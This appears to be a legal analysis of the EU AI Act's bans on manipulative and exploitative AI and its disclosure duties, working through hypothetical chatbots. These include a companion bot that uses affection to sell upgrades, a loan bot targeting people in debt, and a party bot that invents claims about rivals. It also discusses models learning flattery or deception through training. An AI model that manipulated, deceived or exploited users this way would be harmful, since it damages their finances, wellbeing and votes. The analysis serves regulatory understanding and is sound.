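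The Commission considers the harm serious when a chatbot encourages users to hurt themselves or sells fraudulent products at great cost to the buyers, or when a companion app creates emotional dependence with a risk of suicidal behaviour. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not serious enough for the ban to apply. Nor does the ban normally cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, even if they feel some stress. A companion app that is designed to seem human and keeps people talking longer is also outside the ban, unless it is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

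It is less clear whether the ban covers small losses spread over many people. The number of people affected counts towards whether the harm is significant, but the European Commission also says that the individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case". If a chatbot manipulated 100,000 customers into paying €30 too much each, they would lose €3 million in total, but on the Commission's reading the ban probably wouldn't apply, because no single customer would have lost much.

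Harm can also build up slowly. A companion chatbot might echo a user's low mood every evening for months until the user becomes seriously ill. The ban is built around decisions, but the Commission, citing recital 29, takes accumulated harm into account. It notes that psychological harm may not be visible at first, and says it does not matter when the harm appears.

The other conditions are harder to meet in such a case. It is unclear whether a chatbot that simply mirrors what it hears has used a manipulative technique, or which decision the user took that they would not otherwise have taken. Under recital 29, a provider is also not responsible for outside causes that it could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The European Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider knows nothing about. Someone who talks to a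 companion chatbot every evening for months may well have such events in their life. The ban can cover slow harm in principle, but it may do so in few cases.

To judge whether harm was reasonably likely, the Commission considers whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen it and whether they took suitable measures against it. It recommends that they be open about how the system works and what it cannot do, give users control, comply with other laws and follow good industry practice. These considerations and recommendations do not appear in Article 5 itself.

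### Exploiting age, disability or a person's situation

Unlike the ban on manipulation, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. An open and truthful offer can breach it if the offer exploits a protected vulnerability and significant harm is likely. The ban also doesn't require that the person's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired. The European Commission explains that the vulnerabilities of children and the other protected groups already reduce that ability. It calls this the only noteworthy difference in how the two bans treat distortion of behaviour, but the exploitation ban also omits the manipulation ban's wording about a decision the person would not otherwise have taken. An authority therefore has less to show once it has established that the person belongs to a protected group.

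Vulnerability due to age covers both children under 18 and older people. The European Commission gives the example of an AI toy that offers a child digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Children also become attached to chatbots more easily than adults do, so a design that imitates human emotion can exploit them even if it might only entertain an adult. For older people, the typical case is a system that targets those with reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary insurance or deceptive investments.

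Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment. A chatbot that offers support to people with mental disabilities breaches the ban if it uses their limited capacities to sell them expensive medical products in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that blind users cannot operate is badly designed, but it doesn't exploit their disability.

"A specific social or economic situation" has the least certain scope of these categories. Recital 29 mentions people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The European Commission takes the phrase to mean a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. It expects these characteristics to be relatively stable, but accepts that temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status can qualify.

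Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under the ban on exploiting vulnerable people. The Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely or hold a grievance, so neither is specific to a social or economic situation. The person must also be susceptible "due to" belonging to one of the protected groups. A chatbot that exploits a retired man's loneliness, for example, does not necessarily exploit his age.

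The same reasoning probably excludes most passing states that a chatbot can detect in a conversation, such as distress after a breakup or dread of another day at work. A depressive illness that has lasted for years may be a disability, but one terrible week almost certainly isn't. Article 5(1)(b) protects the customer who fears eviction if the fear comes from unmanageable debt, but not if the customer has savings and a secure job and just worries a great deal.

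This leaves a gap for language models, which can respond to a user's mood within a sentence or two without knowing which group the user belongs to. The European Commission partly fills this gap with the manipulation ban, which may cover the exploitation of loneliness and of groups that Article 5(1)(b) leaves out. The Commission also considers advertising software manipulative if it secretly infers people's emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A chatbot that waits until a user is lonely to suggest an expensive subscription looks much the same. Neither ban is likely to apply if the chatbot makes the offer openly and truthfully, without having chosen the moment.

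A company can exploit a vulnerable group without seeking it out. The European Commission gives the example of a personalised chatbot that identifies discontent among users who happen to be migrants and pushes them towards violent extremism. A system that treats poor people worse because of skewed training data does not automatically exploit them. That changes if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is likely and does nothing to correct the system.

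The ban still applies when a company uses a stand-in for poverty, such as targeting low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans, if significant financial harm is likely. Choosing customers by their brand of phone, the size of their city or how often they travel does not count as exploitation, because those details are too weakly linked to membership of a vulnerable group. A bank may also consider a client's age or finances when it offers a mortgage, provided it complies with the relevant laws and designs the system to protect vulnerable clients.

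When a case seems to fall under both bans, the European Commission looks at which aspect is dominant. If a chatbot puts the same pressure on everyone, Article 5(1)(a) applies, although the effect on vulnerable users still counts. If it targets pensioners because they are pensioners, Article 5(1)(b) applies.

### Does "purposefully" require a person's intent?

The manipulation ban in the Commission's 2021 proposal covered only "subliminal techniques", and only where the system was meant to distort behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and distortion that the system causes without being meant to. They also added financial and economic harm, and extended the exploitation ban to vulnerabilities arising from people's social or economic situation. The final text is narrower in one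 respect, because it requires the harm to be significant and the 2021 version did not.

Two parts of the final wording are therefore in tension. The phrase "or the effect" means that nobody needs to have wanted the distortion, but "purposefully", which describes the techniques, seems to require a purpose.

The article can apply even if a company does not intend to distort people's behaviour or to harm them, though harm must be at least reasonably likely. The dispute is only about whether the company must intend to use a manipulative technique.

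A lawyer defending a chatbot company would start by arguing that, in ordinary language, only people and organisations have purposes, while software does things because of how they built it. On this view, the ban covers a company that decides to use emotional pressure, but not one whose model learned to use it without the company noticing. The words "or the effect" would still matter, because they would cover a company that designs a chatbot to make users feel guilty about logging off, merely to keep them talking, when some of those users then make ruinous decisions that the company never sought. The lawyer could add that a rule with such high fines should be clear about who is at fault.

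The European Commission disagrees and reads the ban as covering systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It bases this on the grammar of the article, in which the AI system, not the company, deploys the technique. The Act's definition of an AI system supports this reading, since under it a system's objectives may be implicit. The Future of Privacy Forum also concludes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate.

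The Commission's reading, that the ban does not require human intent, is the stronger one. Impaired judgement harms a user just as much when the developers did not expect it, and the amendments to the 2021 proposal moved the ban away from intent. If the Court of Justice required human intent, the ban would miss much of the persuasive behaviour that language models acquire in training, which distinguishes them from older sales software. However, the Commission's reading gives "purposefully" little meaning beyond excluding accidents.

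It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deception. The phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" could require purpose for both, or only for manipulation. The European Commission lists "deceptive techniques" without the adverb and treats an effect of deceiving people as enough. If a court applied "purposefully" to both, the ban would be harder to apply to a chatbot's false claims.

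### Learned habits, accidents and invented facts

The European Commission describes two ways in which a system can learn to manipulate. Its training material may contain many examples of manipulation, or it may learn from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If flattery or emotional pressure earns good ratings, the model will produce more of it. A system may also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance at the task, and the ban can apply in all of these cases.

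The European Commission does not count "merely incidental" manipulation as purposeful, but it gives no test for telling incidental behaviour from learned behaviour. Almost everything a language model does comes from training, so origin alone can't distinguish them. How regularly the behaviour occurs would be a more workable guide. If a companion chatbot makes a user feel guilty once in a million conversations, that is an accident, but it is hard to call the behaviour incidental when it happens nearly every time somebody says goodbye, whatever the developers intended.

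The exception for incidental manipulation also requires the provider to have taken suitable measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. This is an odd reading of "purposefully", because a lack of safeguards doesn't make accidental manipulation purposeful. In practice, the European Commission has added something like a duty of care to the ban. Providers must look for manipulative behaviour and reduce it, and those who do so properly have a good chance of staying outside the ban. This is a sensible result, but a company that neglected its safeguards could argue in court that Article 5(1)(a) contains no such duty.

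The Commission takes a similar approach to hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce without anyone intending them. Given the current limits of the technology, a chatbot that "incidentally" presents false information "may not" be using deceptive techniques. The Commission expects users to be properly informed, safeguards to be built in, and the system not to be intended or deployed for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely. Even a system that meets these conditions is not certain to be exempt. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary mentions only the first condition, describing an exception for providers that have told users that false information is possible.

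A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is a weak protection on its own, because readers still don't know which sentences are wrong. It is also doubtful that every false claim is incidental, because accuracy fell when researchers made chatbots more persuasive. A company that trains its chatbot to persuade and sees false claims increase in its own tests can hardly call them accidental.

A chatbot can also deceive by choosing which true facts to mention, or by stating an uncertain claim with great confidence. The definition in the guidelines covers misleading as well as false information. The European Commission also notes that, in consumer law, the Court of Justice has treated accurate information as potentially misleading because of how a trader presents it. Selective use of true facts can therefore count as deception under the ban, and a provider that measures only factual errors would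 miss it.

### What counts as lawful persuasion

Transparency is the main test of lawful persuasion. Under the European Commission's high standard, a persuasive system should explain its objectives and how it works, give relevant and accurate information, and help people evaluate what they hear. Persuasion also tends to serve both sides' interests, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Appeals to emotion are acceptable within these limits.

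Few sales or campaign chatbots would fully meet this description. But a chatbot that falls short of lawful persuasion is not automatically banned. The ban applies only if it also materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Much dubious influence will be neither lawful persuasion nor banned under Article 5, though it may breach consumer or data protection law.

Consent can make even subliminal methods acceptable. The European Commission gives the example of an app that uses them to teach a foreign language to people who know this and freely agree. Recital 29 similarly allows medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, if the patient explicitly consents and the treatment follows the law and medical standards. It also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban could therefore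 apply to personalised advertising only if it involves something more, such as deception or the exploitation of a weakness.

### A clearer standard for intimate images

The AI Omnibus's new bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material include a rule about unintended behaviour, which the manipulation ban lacks. The Commission's proposal did not change Article 5, and the idea for the new bans came from political groups in the European Parliament and several member states, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports.

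A provider breaches the new bans if the system's intended purpose is to produce the material. It also breaches them if the system's design or training makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A recital in the amending regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

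If the legislators had written the manipulation ban this way, much of the argument about "purposefully" would disappear. An authority could ask whether a chatbot predictably puts emotional pressure on users who hesitate, and what the provider had done to prevent it. The Commission's guidelines come close to this in how they treat incidental behaviour and foreseeable harm but, unlike the standard for images, they are not legally binding.

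The contrast could help either side in court. A chatbot company might argue that the legislators knew in 2026 how to make providers responsible for foreseeable outcomes, and chose not to do so for manipulation. An authority could reply that the legislators expressly limited the image bans, and that the manipulation ban has no such limits. On that argument, a chatbot that met every condition of Article 5(1)(a) would be banned even if it had good safeguards. Neither inference is very strong, because the Omnibus did not reopen the manipulation ban.

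A business that deploys an AI system breaches the image bans only if it uses the system in order to produce the forbidden material. Accidental generation is excluded, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. But under the manipulation ban, an effect on behaviour can be enough. A shop that installs a chatbot in good faith could therefore be responsible for manipulation it did not intend, at least if it could have foreseen the harm and did nothing.

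The image bans are also easier to test. A tester can enter the same request a hundred times and count the forbidden pictures, without having to prove that they changed anybody's behaviour or caused significant harm. Manipulation is harder to test because it depends on what happens in the reader's mind. A tester can count how often a chatbot mentions eviction to a hesitant customer, but that count doesn't show whether the customer signed because of it. Adding the words "foreseeable and reproducible" to the manipulation ban would clarify what providers must prevent, but it would still be hard to show that a chatbot's words changed someone's behaviour.

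The Commission has not revised its February 2025 guidelines on manipulation and exploitation to take account of any of this, so its position on learned and incidental manipulation is unchanged. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that those guidelines do not cover the new image bans. Separate draft guidelines on the image bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and will complement the existing ones, according to the European Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission promised in 2025 to review the original guidelines regularly as it gains experience with the bans and as technology changes.

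## Which consumer and political uses the bans would catch

Suppose five companies and one political party each offer a chatbot in the EU that influences people in a questionable way. Only one of the six, a loan adviser that targets people in debt, would very probably breach the bans. Most of the others probably would not, either because nobody is harmed enough or because it is unclear whether a changed vote counts as harm.

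These outcomes are predictions based mainly on the Act and the Commission's guidelines because, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), nobody had reported any formal enforcement action over a prohibited practice by April 2026.

### A shopping assistant that hides paid rankings

A shopper asks an online assistant for the best coffee machine under €200. It lists three and calls the top one "the best match for what you told me". The manufacturer paid for the top position, but the assistant never mentions the payment.

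This is probably a deceptive technique, because the shopper believes that the ranking reflects their needs. The European Commission also counts "dark patterns" (interface designs that mislead or pressure people) as manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm. The effect on behaviour is plausible too, because shoppers in the book experiment chose sponsored titles nearly three times as often with a chatbot that promoted them as with a search engine.

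The deciding condition is significant harm. Someone who ends up with a slightly worse coffee machine, or pays €20 too much for it, hasn't suffered significant harm, so the ban very probably doesn't apply even though the company hid the payments on purpose. The ban could apply if the assistant ranked investments and steered people into losing their savings.

### Small losses spread over many people

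In a hypothetical case, a shopping assistant with 10 million users steers each of them, once, to a product that costs €12 more than an equally good one. The users lose €120 million in total, but each loses only €12.

An authority that wanted to add these losses up would start with the words "group of persons" in Article 5(1)(a), which covers significant harm to a person, to another person or to a group. If every member had to suffer significant harm individually, the reference to groups would add very little, because significant harm to one person is already enough. The European Commission also lists the number of people affected among the factors that make harm significant, and it tells authorities to consider the scale of harm even for minor injuries such as bruises.

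The company would reply that the Commission also wants the effects on individuals to be significant in every case. It could add that the reference to groups has a different purpose. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament's amendments extended the ban to groups to prevent discriminatory effects. The Commission's example is a deepfake that also harms other people of the same ethnic origin or gender as the person it depicts. The customers of a shopping assistant share no such characteristic.

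The wording of the exploitation ban gives even less support for adding up losses, because Article 5(1)(b) mentions only harm to "that person or another person". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that applying the ban requires assessing the concrete probability of significant harm to individuals. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the two bans consistently and to consider wider harm to groups under both, but it does not explain how to add up individual losses.

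Part of the difficulty is that the Commission derived its criteria by analogy from other EU laws, and the two court judgments it cites concern protected nature sites. Many small disturbances can together ruin one wetland. It is harder to treat overcharged shoppers' losses as a single harm, because each shopper's loss is separate.

Losses that one person suffers over time are easier to add up. Recital 29 of the EU AI Act expressly includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". If the assistant cost the same user €12 a month for five years, that user would lose €720, which could be significant for a poor household. The Commission also says that short-lived, reversible effects may matter more if they occur frequently.

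An authority would therefore have a better case against a company that repeatedly overcharges a few poor customers than against one that takes €12 once from 10 million people. Under the current guidelines, the €120 million loss probably falls outside the ban, although the wording of Article 5(1)(a) would allow a court to decide otherwise.

### Personalised advertising

The European Commission says that using AI to personalise advertising according to people's preferences is "not inherently manipulative". A chatbot can show a user who is training for a marathon a labelled advertisement for running shoes. Personalised advertising can become manipulative if it uses deception or exploits a weakness. For example, a chatbot might use the news that a user's father has just died to press them that evening to buy an expensive memorial package, while presenting the offer as independent advice.

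Recital 29 of the EU AI Act protects ordinary advertising practices only if they comply with the applicable law. The European Commission says that following data protection law, consumer law and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) helps to reduce the risk of manipulation. Consent can also be necessary, for example when a social network personalises advertisements with data about what its users do on other services. A separate regulation requires people's explicit consent before anyone uses their personal data to target them with online political advertising. The Commission expects that regulation to help keep such advertising within lawful persuasion.

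Complying with these laws is good evidence in a company's favor, but it doesn't guarantee that Article 5 won't apply, and breaking them doesn't automatically trigger the ban. The shopping assistant probably loses the protection for lawful advertising because it hides paid rankings, but an authority would still have to show significant harm.

Companies that target advertisements also have to consider the Act's ban on social scoring, which covers some ways of rating people by their behaviour or characteristics. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the Commission places targeted commercial advertising outside that ban too, subject to conditions.

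### A companion chatbot that sells upgrades through affection

A man has talked to a companion chatbot every night for months. One evening it tells him that it feels closer to people on the €20 plan and hates having to say goodnight so early, and he upgrades.

The technique is probably manipulative, and the aim of distorting his behaviour is fairly clear. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements, and says such a system has the objective of distorting behaviour. The provider can't rely on a notice that the companion is a machine. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that such notices don't prevent close emotional attachment, and points to evidence that they may even deepen users' trust.

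The outcome depends on whether the harm is significant, and one €20 upgrade is far from enough. The case is much stronger if the upgrade gives the man unlimited conversation at night, he stops seeing his friends, and he keeps buying extras with his rent money. The harm must also result from the purchase that the chatbot induced. If the upgrade only changed the companion's voice, it would be hard to connect the purchase to a later depression.

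If the provider's own records showed that a small share of users spent hundreds of euros a month and talked to the companion through the night, the provider could hardly argue that serious harm was unforeseeable.

If the user were 14, the exploitation ban would be the natural ban to apply, and the chatbot would probably breach that ban if it fostered unhealthy attachment. The European Commission says that a risk adults could accept is often unacceptable for children. A lonely adult has to rely on the manipulation ban instead.

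Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, uses the companion app Replika as a case study and argues that the manipulation ban is too narrow and that EU law assumes people are more rational and free than they are. The ban partly meets this criticism because it also covers people who notice the pressure but can't resist it. For the man with the €20 upgrade, the harm threshold is the greater obstacle to applying the ban.

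### A loan adviser that targets people in debt

A lender's chatbot identifies users who have missed payments on other loans and offers them €5,000 at 35% interest a year. It states the terms correctly. A borrower who pays nothing back owes about €1,750 in interest after twelve months.

This case falls under the exploitation ban, which doesn't require deception. The outcome depends mainly on whether the chatbot exploits a vulnerability due to a "specific social or economic situation". The European Commission says over-indebtedness may qualify, and its example of predatory loan advertising in poor postcodes is very similar to this case. It also warns about insurance pricing that exploits people's situation by charging those on lower incomes more for the same cover.

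The other conditions are easier to meet. Expensive new debt can cause significant financial harm to somebody who is already behind on payments. A lender that picks such people because they are desperate has a weak defence if it argues that they wanted loans anyway and its chatbot merely offered one. That argument would be more convincing if the chatbot offered every visitor the same loan and some of them happened to be in debt.

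Targeting people in debt isn't unlawful in itself. If the chatbot found the same people and offered to combine their debts into one cheaper loan, it would be helping them. The lender's targeting is exploitative because of the high price and the likely damage. The ban would very probably apply, although the Commission says only that over-indebtedness "may" be covered.

### A chatbot that recommends the wrong party

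A voter tells a general-purpose chatbot what they think about taxes, housing and migration. Their views match those of a small centrist party, but the chatbot recommends a larger one because its training data contained far more about large parties. Nobody at the company intended this. The Dutch data protection authority found a similar pattern with the centre-right CDA in 2025.

The bans depend on whether a system uses a manipulative or deceptive technique, and a skew in its answers that nobody knows about probably doesn't count as one. The European Commission makes allowances for false information that a chatbot gives incidentally.

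That allowance is weaker for elections, because the Commission limits it to systems that are neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive areas. A product that its provider advertises as a voting guide is certainly deployed in elections, but the Commission does not say whether an all-purpose chatbot is too, merely because it answers questions about them.

If a regulator publishes test results showing that a chatbot's recommendations are skewed, and the provider leaves the chatbot unchanged through the next campaign, the provider can no longer easily call the wrong recommendations incidental. An authority would still have to show significant harm.

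### A party's persuasion bot that invents facts

A party launches a chatbot under its own name to win over undecided voters. It tells a pensioner that a rival party will cut her pension by a third, which the rival has never proposed. The party's staff saw the chatbot make up claims like this during testing but launched it anyway.

This is a deceptive technique. The party can't treat the false claim as an innocent error, because it built the bot for an election and knew about the problem. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights organisation, reads the ban as targeting both manipulation and disinformation. Labelling the bot as a machine might not be enough to avoid the ban. The European Commission accepts that a chatbot can deceive people despite such a label, and that the ban may then apply if all its other conditions are met.

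The pensioner votes for the party that deceived her. She has lost no money and her health is fine, so whether the ban applies depends on whether her changed vote counts as significant harm. Harm would be easier to show if the bot had given her the wrong polling date and she had missed the election, or if it had incited her to attack a candidate.

The bot will probably also be a high-risk system when the rules for such systems start to apply in December 2027. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems include chatbots that political actors use to persuade voters.

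### A provider that slants its chatbot

The owners of an AI company favour one party. They train their model to describe that party's policies a little more warmly than other parties', while the company tells users that its chatbot is neutral.

Article 5's bans cover AI systems, not models, so they can apply if the company runs the chatbot itself. If the company only sells access to the model, the providers of the systems are the businesses that build chatbots on it, and they may not know about the slant. The company that caused the slant would then be accountable mainly under the separate rules for models.

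If the company does run the chatbot, its false claim of neutrality is deceptive, and its objective is to change how people vote. But the manipulation ban also requires a decision that people would not otherwise have made, and the outcome probably depends on this condition. The company could cite the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which eight weeks of covert arguments had almost no effect, and argue that a milder slant is unlikely to change anyone's vote.

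An authority could reply that even a tiny effect matters when the audience is large. In a hypothetical case where the slant led one in a thousand of 5 million users to vote differently, it would change 5,000 votes. But nobody could identify those voters, and detecting so small an effect would take an enormous experiment.

Evidence that an algorithm favours one political side is easier to find than evidence of how this affects voters. The University of Groningen's *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, a chapter of an open textbook, reports that the algorithms of TikTok, X and Instagram favoured the right during Germany's 2025 federal election. Users who followed politics but supported no party received over two right-leaning recommendations for every left-leaning one. That finding doesn't show how many people changed their vote, or whether any of the companies intended the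 imbalance.

### Is a changed vote significant harm?

A deceived voter has lost the chance to decide based on the truth. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls this "process harm", meaning that manipulation wrongs people by subverting their deliberation, whatever happens next. The bans, however, depend mainly on harmful outcomes. If process harm were enough, almost any successful manipulation would meet the harm condition, and the word "significant" would add little. An authority would therefore have to show that the changed vote is itself a harmful outcome.

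Recital 29 of the EU AI Act refers to harms "in particular" to health and financial interests, so other harms can count. In *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the European Partnership for Democracy accepts that protecting elections is not a specific purpose of the Act. But it points out that the Act's aims include protecting democracy and fundamental rights, among them the right to vote in European Parliament elections. The Commission also names elections as an area where serious harm is likely.

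The European Commission describes the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic, and says that harm to society can add to them. On misinformation aimed at vulnerable groups, it warns of polarisation and radicalisation that could lead to violence. It gives no example in which a changed vote is itself a significant harm. Data protection law has special rules for automated decisions with a "significant effect" on people, and the Future of Privacy Forum says that profiling voters for political targeting could have such an effect without causing significant harm.

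It is also hard to say who suffers the harm. The pensioner will receive the same pension however she voted, unless her vote decided the election. A losing candidate fits the wording better, since the Act covers harm to "another person" and losing a seat means losing a salary. But candidates also lose seats because of honest arguments, so an authority would have to show that the deception caused the loss.

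Voters as a group are the most convincing victim, because they may get a government they would not have chosen if they had known the truth. Adding up small effects makes more sense for votes than for prices, because changed votes all affect a single result, much as many small disturbances affect one nature site. The 10 million overcharged shoppers each have a separate loss. The argument about votes works only if enough of them change to put the result in doubt.

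The ballot is secret, so an authority can't check how the pensioner voted. She may not know how she would have voted without the bot. But the European Commission accepts sufficient signs that the system is likely to affect behaviour, based on scientific methods and what is known about its influence in real life.

A randomised experiment could provide such signs. Half the participants would talk to the party's bot and half to a version that makes no false claims, and researchers would compare how the two groups intended to vote. This would separate the effect of the false claims from the effect of ordinary persuasion. But the experiment might well find no difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, so the party could argue that a truthful bot would have persuaded the pensioner too.

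Even a clear difference between the groups might mean that only a few people in every hundred were affected. The party would then say that the average voter was unaffected, and the Commission asks authorities to consider an average member of the targeted group. However, the Commission notes that the equivalent test in consumer law isn't statistical. A court judges for itself how people typically react and doesn't need proof that a particular percentage changed their minds.

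Election courts don't always look for proof about individual voters either. *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) describes how automated accounts on TikTok inflated the apparent popularity of Călin Georgescu in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled that election without identifying voters who had changed their minds. But the court was judging whether the election as a whole was fair, while an authority applying Article 5 has to connect a particular AI system to people's decisions, and those decisions to significant harm.

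A court could reasonably find significant harm if enough votes were changed to threaten the result, but it is very unlikely to do so if one pensioner was deceived into changing their vote.

### Whether the threshold is too high

The best argument for a high threshold is free speech. If any changed vote counted as significant harm, a regulator would have to decide which campaign arguments had impaired voters' judgement, and a government could pressure it to find fault with the opposition. Companies facing the Act's highest fines might also stop their chatbots from discussing elections, which would deprive voters of accurate answers as well as false ones.

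A high threshold also protects ordinary advertising. Most advertisements try to get people to buy something they would not otherwise have bought, so the condition that a practice must change people's decisions does little to separate acceptable advertising from manipulation. The harm condition keeps a mildly misleading shampoo advertisement out of a ban meant for much worse practices.

Legal certainty is a weaker argument for a high threshold. Companies need to know before a launch whether their product is legal, and a high threshold puts most products clearly outside the ban, but the Act doesn't say where the threshold is. *Significant Harm in EU Law*, a workshop abstract about voice assistants, warns that leaving "significant harm" undefined gives those who interpret the ban more discretion and makes the law less predictable.

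Critics object that the bans miss small harms spread across many people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that chatbots can mislead people with accurate statements and that the Act does little about it. Part of that argument assumes that the manipulation ban requires human intent, but the Commission rejects that reading and also accepts that accurate information can be misleading. The criticism of the high harm threshold is more convincing. Denemark also finds "significant harm" ambiguous and concludes that the Act only partly addresses covert persuasion by AI. A company can exploit the threshold by taking only a little from each of many people.

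The gap left by the AI Act's high threshold of significant harm matters less for shopping, because EU consumer law also prohibits misleading practices and has no such threshold. Consumer law doesn't cover how people vote, so the gap is most serious in politics, where lowering the threshold would also pose the greatest risk to free speech.

Authorities could reduce that risk by starting with false practical information, such as a wrong polling date. Such information is easy to check without judging a political argument, and it can keep people from voting.

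### The six outcomes

| Case | Deciding condition | Likely outcome | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant that hides paid rankings | Significant harm | Not banned for everyday purchases, even if total losses are large | High for one shopper; moderate for the total |
| Companion chatbot that uses affection to sell upgrades | Significant harm | Not banned for one small purchase by an adult; banned if serious dependence or ruinous spending is likely | Moderate |
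| Loan adviser that targets people in debt | Exploitation of an economic situation | Banned if the loans are likely to cause serious financial harm | High |
| Chatbot that recommends the wrong party because of skewed training data | Manipulative or deceptive technique | Not banned while the provider is unaware of the skew | Fairly high; lower once the provider knows |
| Party's bot that invents facts | Significant harm | Probably not banned for isolated votes; possibly banned if it threatens an election result | Low |
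| Provider that slants its chatbot towards its own politics | A decision people would not otherwise have taken | Probably not banned if the slant is mild | Low to moderate |

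## The duty to disclose AI and label its output

A chatbot that does not breach the bans must still tell people that it is a machine. Article 50 of the AI Act contains this duty and several others about disclosing AI, none of which depends on harm. An authority can therefore check compliance with them much more easily than with the bans. They also require much less, because a company can meet them all and still run a chatbot that favours one party or promotes whichever product pays best.

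The table follows the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, which includes the changes of July 2026.

| Subject | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and other interactive systems | Provider | Make sure people learn that they are interacting with AI | This is already obvious |
| Generated audio, images, video and text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made | Standard editing, or no substantial change to the user's material |
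| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | Tell people that the system is operating | Detecting crime |
| Deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | A lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
| Published text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | Human review or editorial control, plus editorial responsibility |

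Law enforcement has exceptions from all five duties. Everyone else must give the information clearly, no later than when a person first encounters the system or its output. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### The notice that a chatbot is a machine

The provider is responsible for the notice, even if another business runs the chatbot. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty covers customer-service bots, voice assistants, companion apps and bots on social networks. The duty does not apply when the AI's output reaches the reader through a person. For example, if a party's canvasser has a chatbot draft every message to a voter but properly reviews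 each one before sending it, nobody has to tell the voter that a chatbot drafted them.

A provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt about this. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot open to the general public does not, because its audience includes children and others who may not realise they are talking to AI.

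One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to disclose that a chatbot is AI. Mentioning it in the terms and conditions or calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not enough. The chatbot must also say that it is AI whenever somebody asks or seems confused about it. In riskier settings, such as companion apps and financial or health advice, the European Commission expects periodic reminders. The Commission's examples don't include voting advice, although it treats elections as a sensitive area in its Article 5 guidelines.

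The separate notice requirement for emotion recognition applies only to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that infers that a user is lonely from what they type.

### Marks that software can read

Marking lets people check whether content came from an AI system. For example, a provider can attach signed data to an image file or hide a watermark in the image itself. In text, a watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers can't see it, so the provider must also make a detection tool available.

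The duty covers a chatbot's ordinary answers, including summaries and paraphrases of other texts, but not spelling corrections, translations or a recommender system that only ranks existing content.

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which sets out how to comply. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final code, providers generally need at least two layers of marking. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 150 English words.

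Persuasive messages can be much shorter than the code's threshold. The elite debaters in the 2026 contest with chatbots typed only about 54 words at a time, and a campaign that generated posts of that length would not reach the threshold.

Detection tools must in principle be free, though smaller providers may charge for heavy use. Journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers always have free access. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's tool separately.

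Systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 have had to mark their output from the start. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The extension covered only marking, so from 2 August older chatbots still had to tell people that they were machines. Content from before 2 August needs no marks.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Text alone can't be a deepfake, however well a chatbot imitates a candidate's style.

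The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic but invented influencer who recommends a face cream therefore counts, as does a picture that makes a product look better than it is. Both count even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone.

People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so the provider's hidden marks are not enough. For an evidently satirical picture of a politician, the deployer can choose a form of disclosure that doesn't interfere with the satire. If the picture also informs people about real events, the ordinary labelling rules apply.

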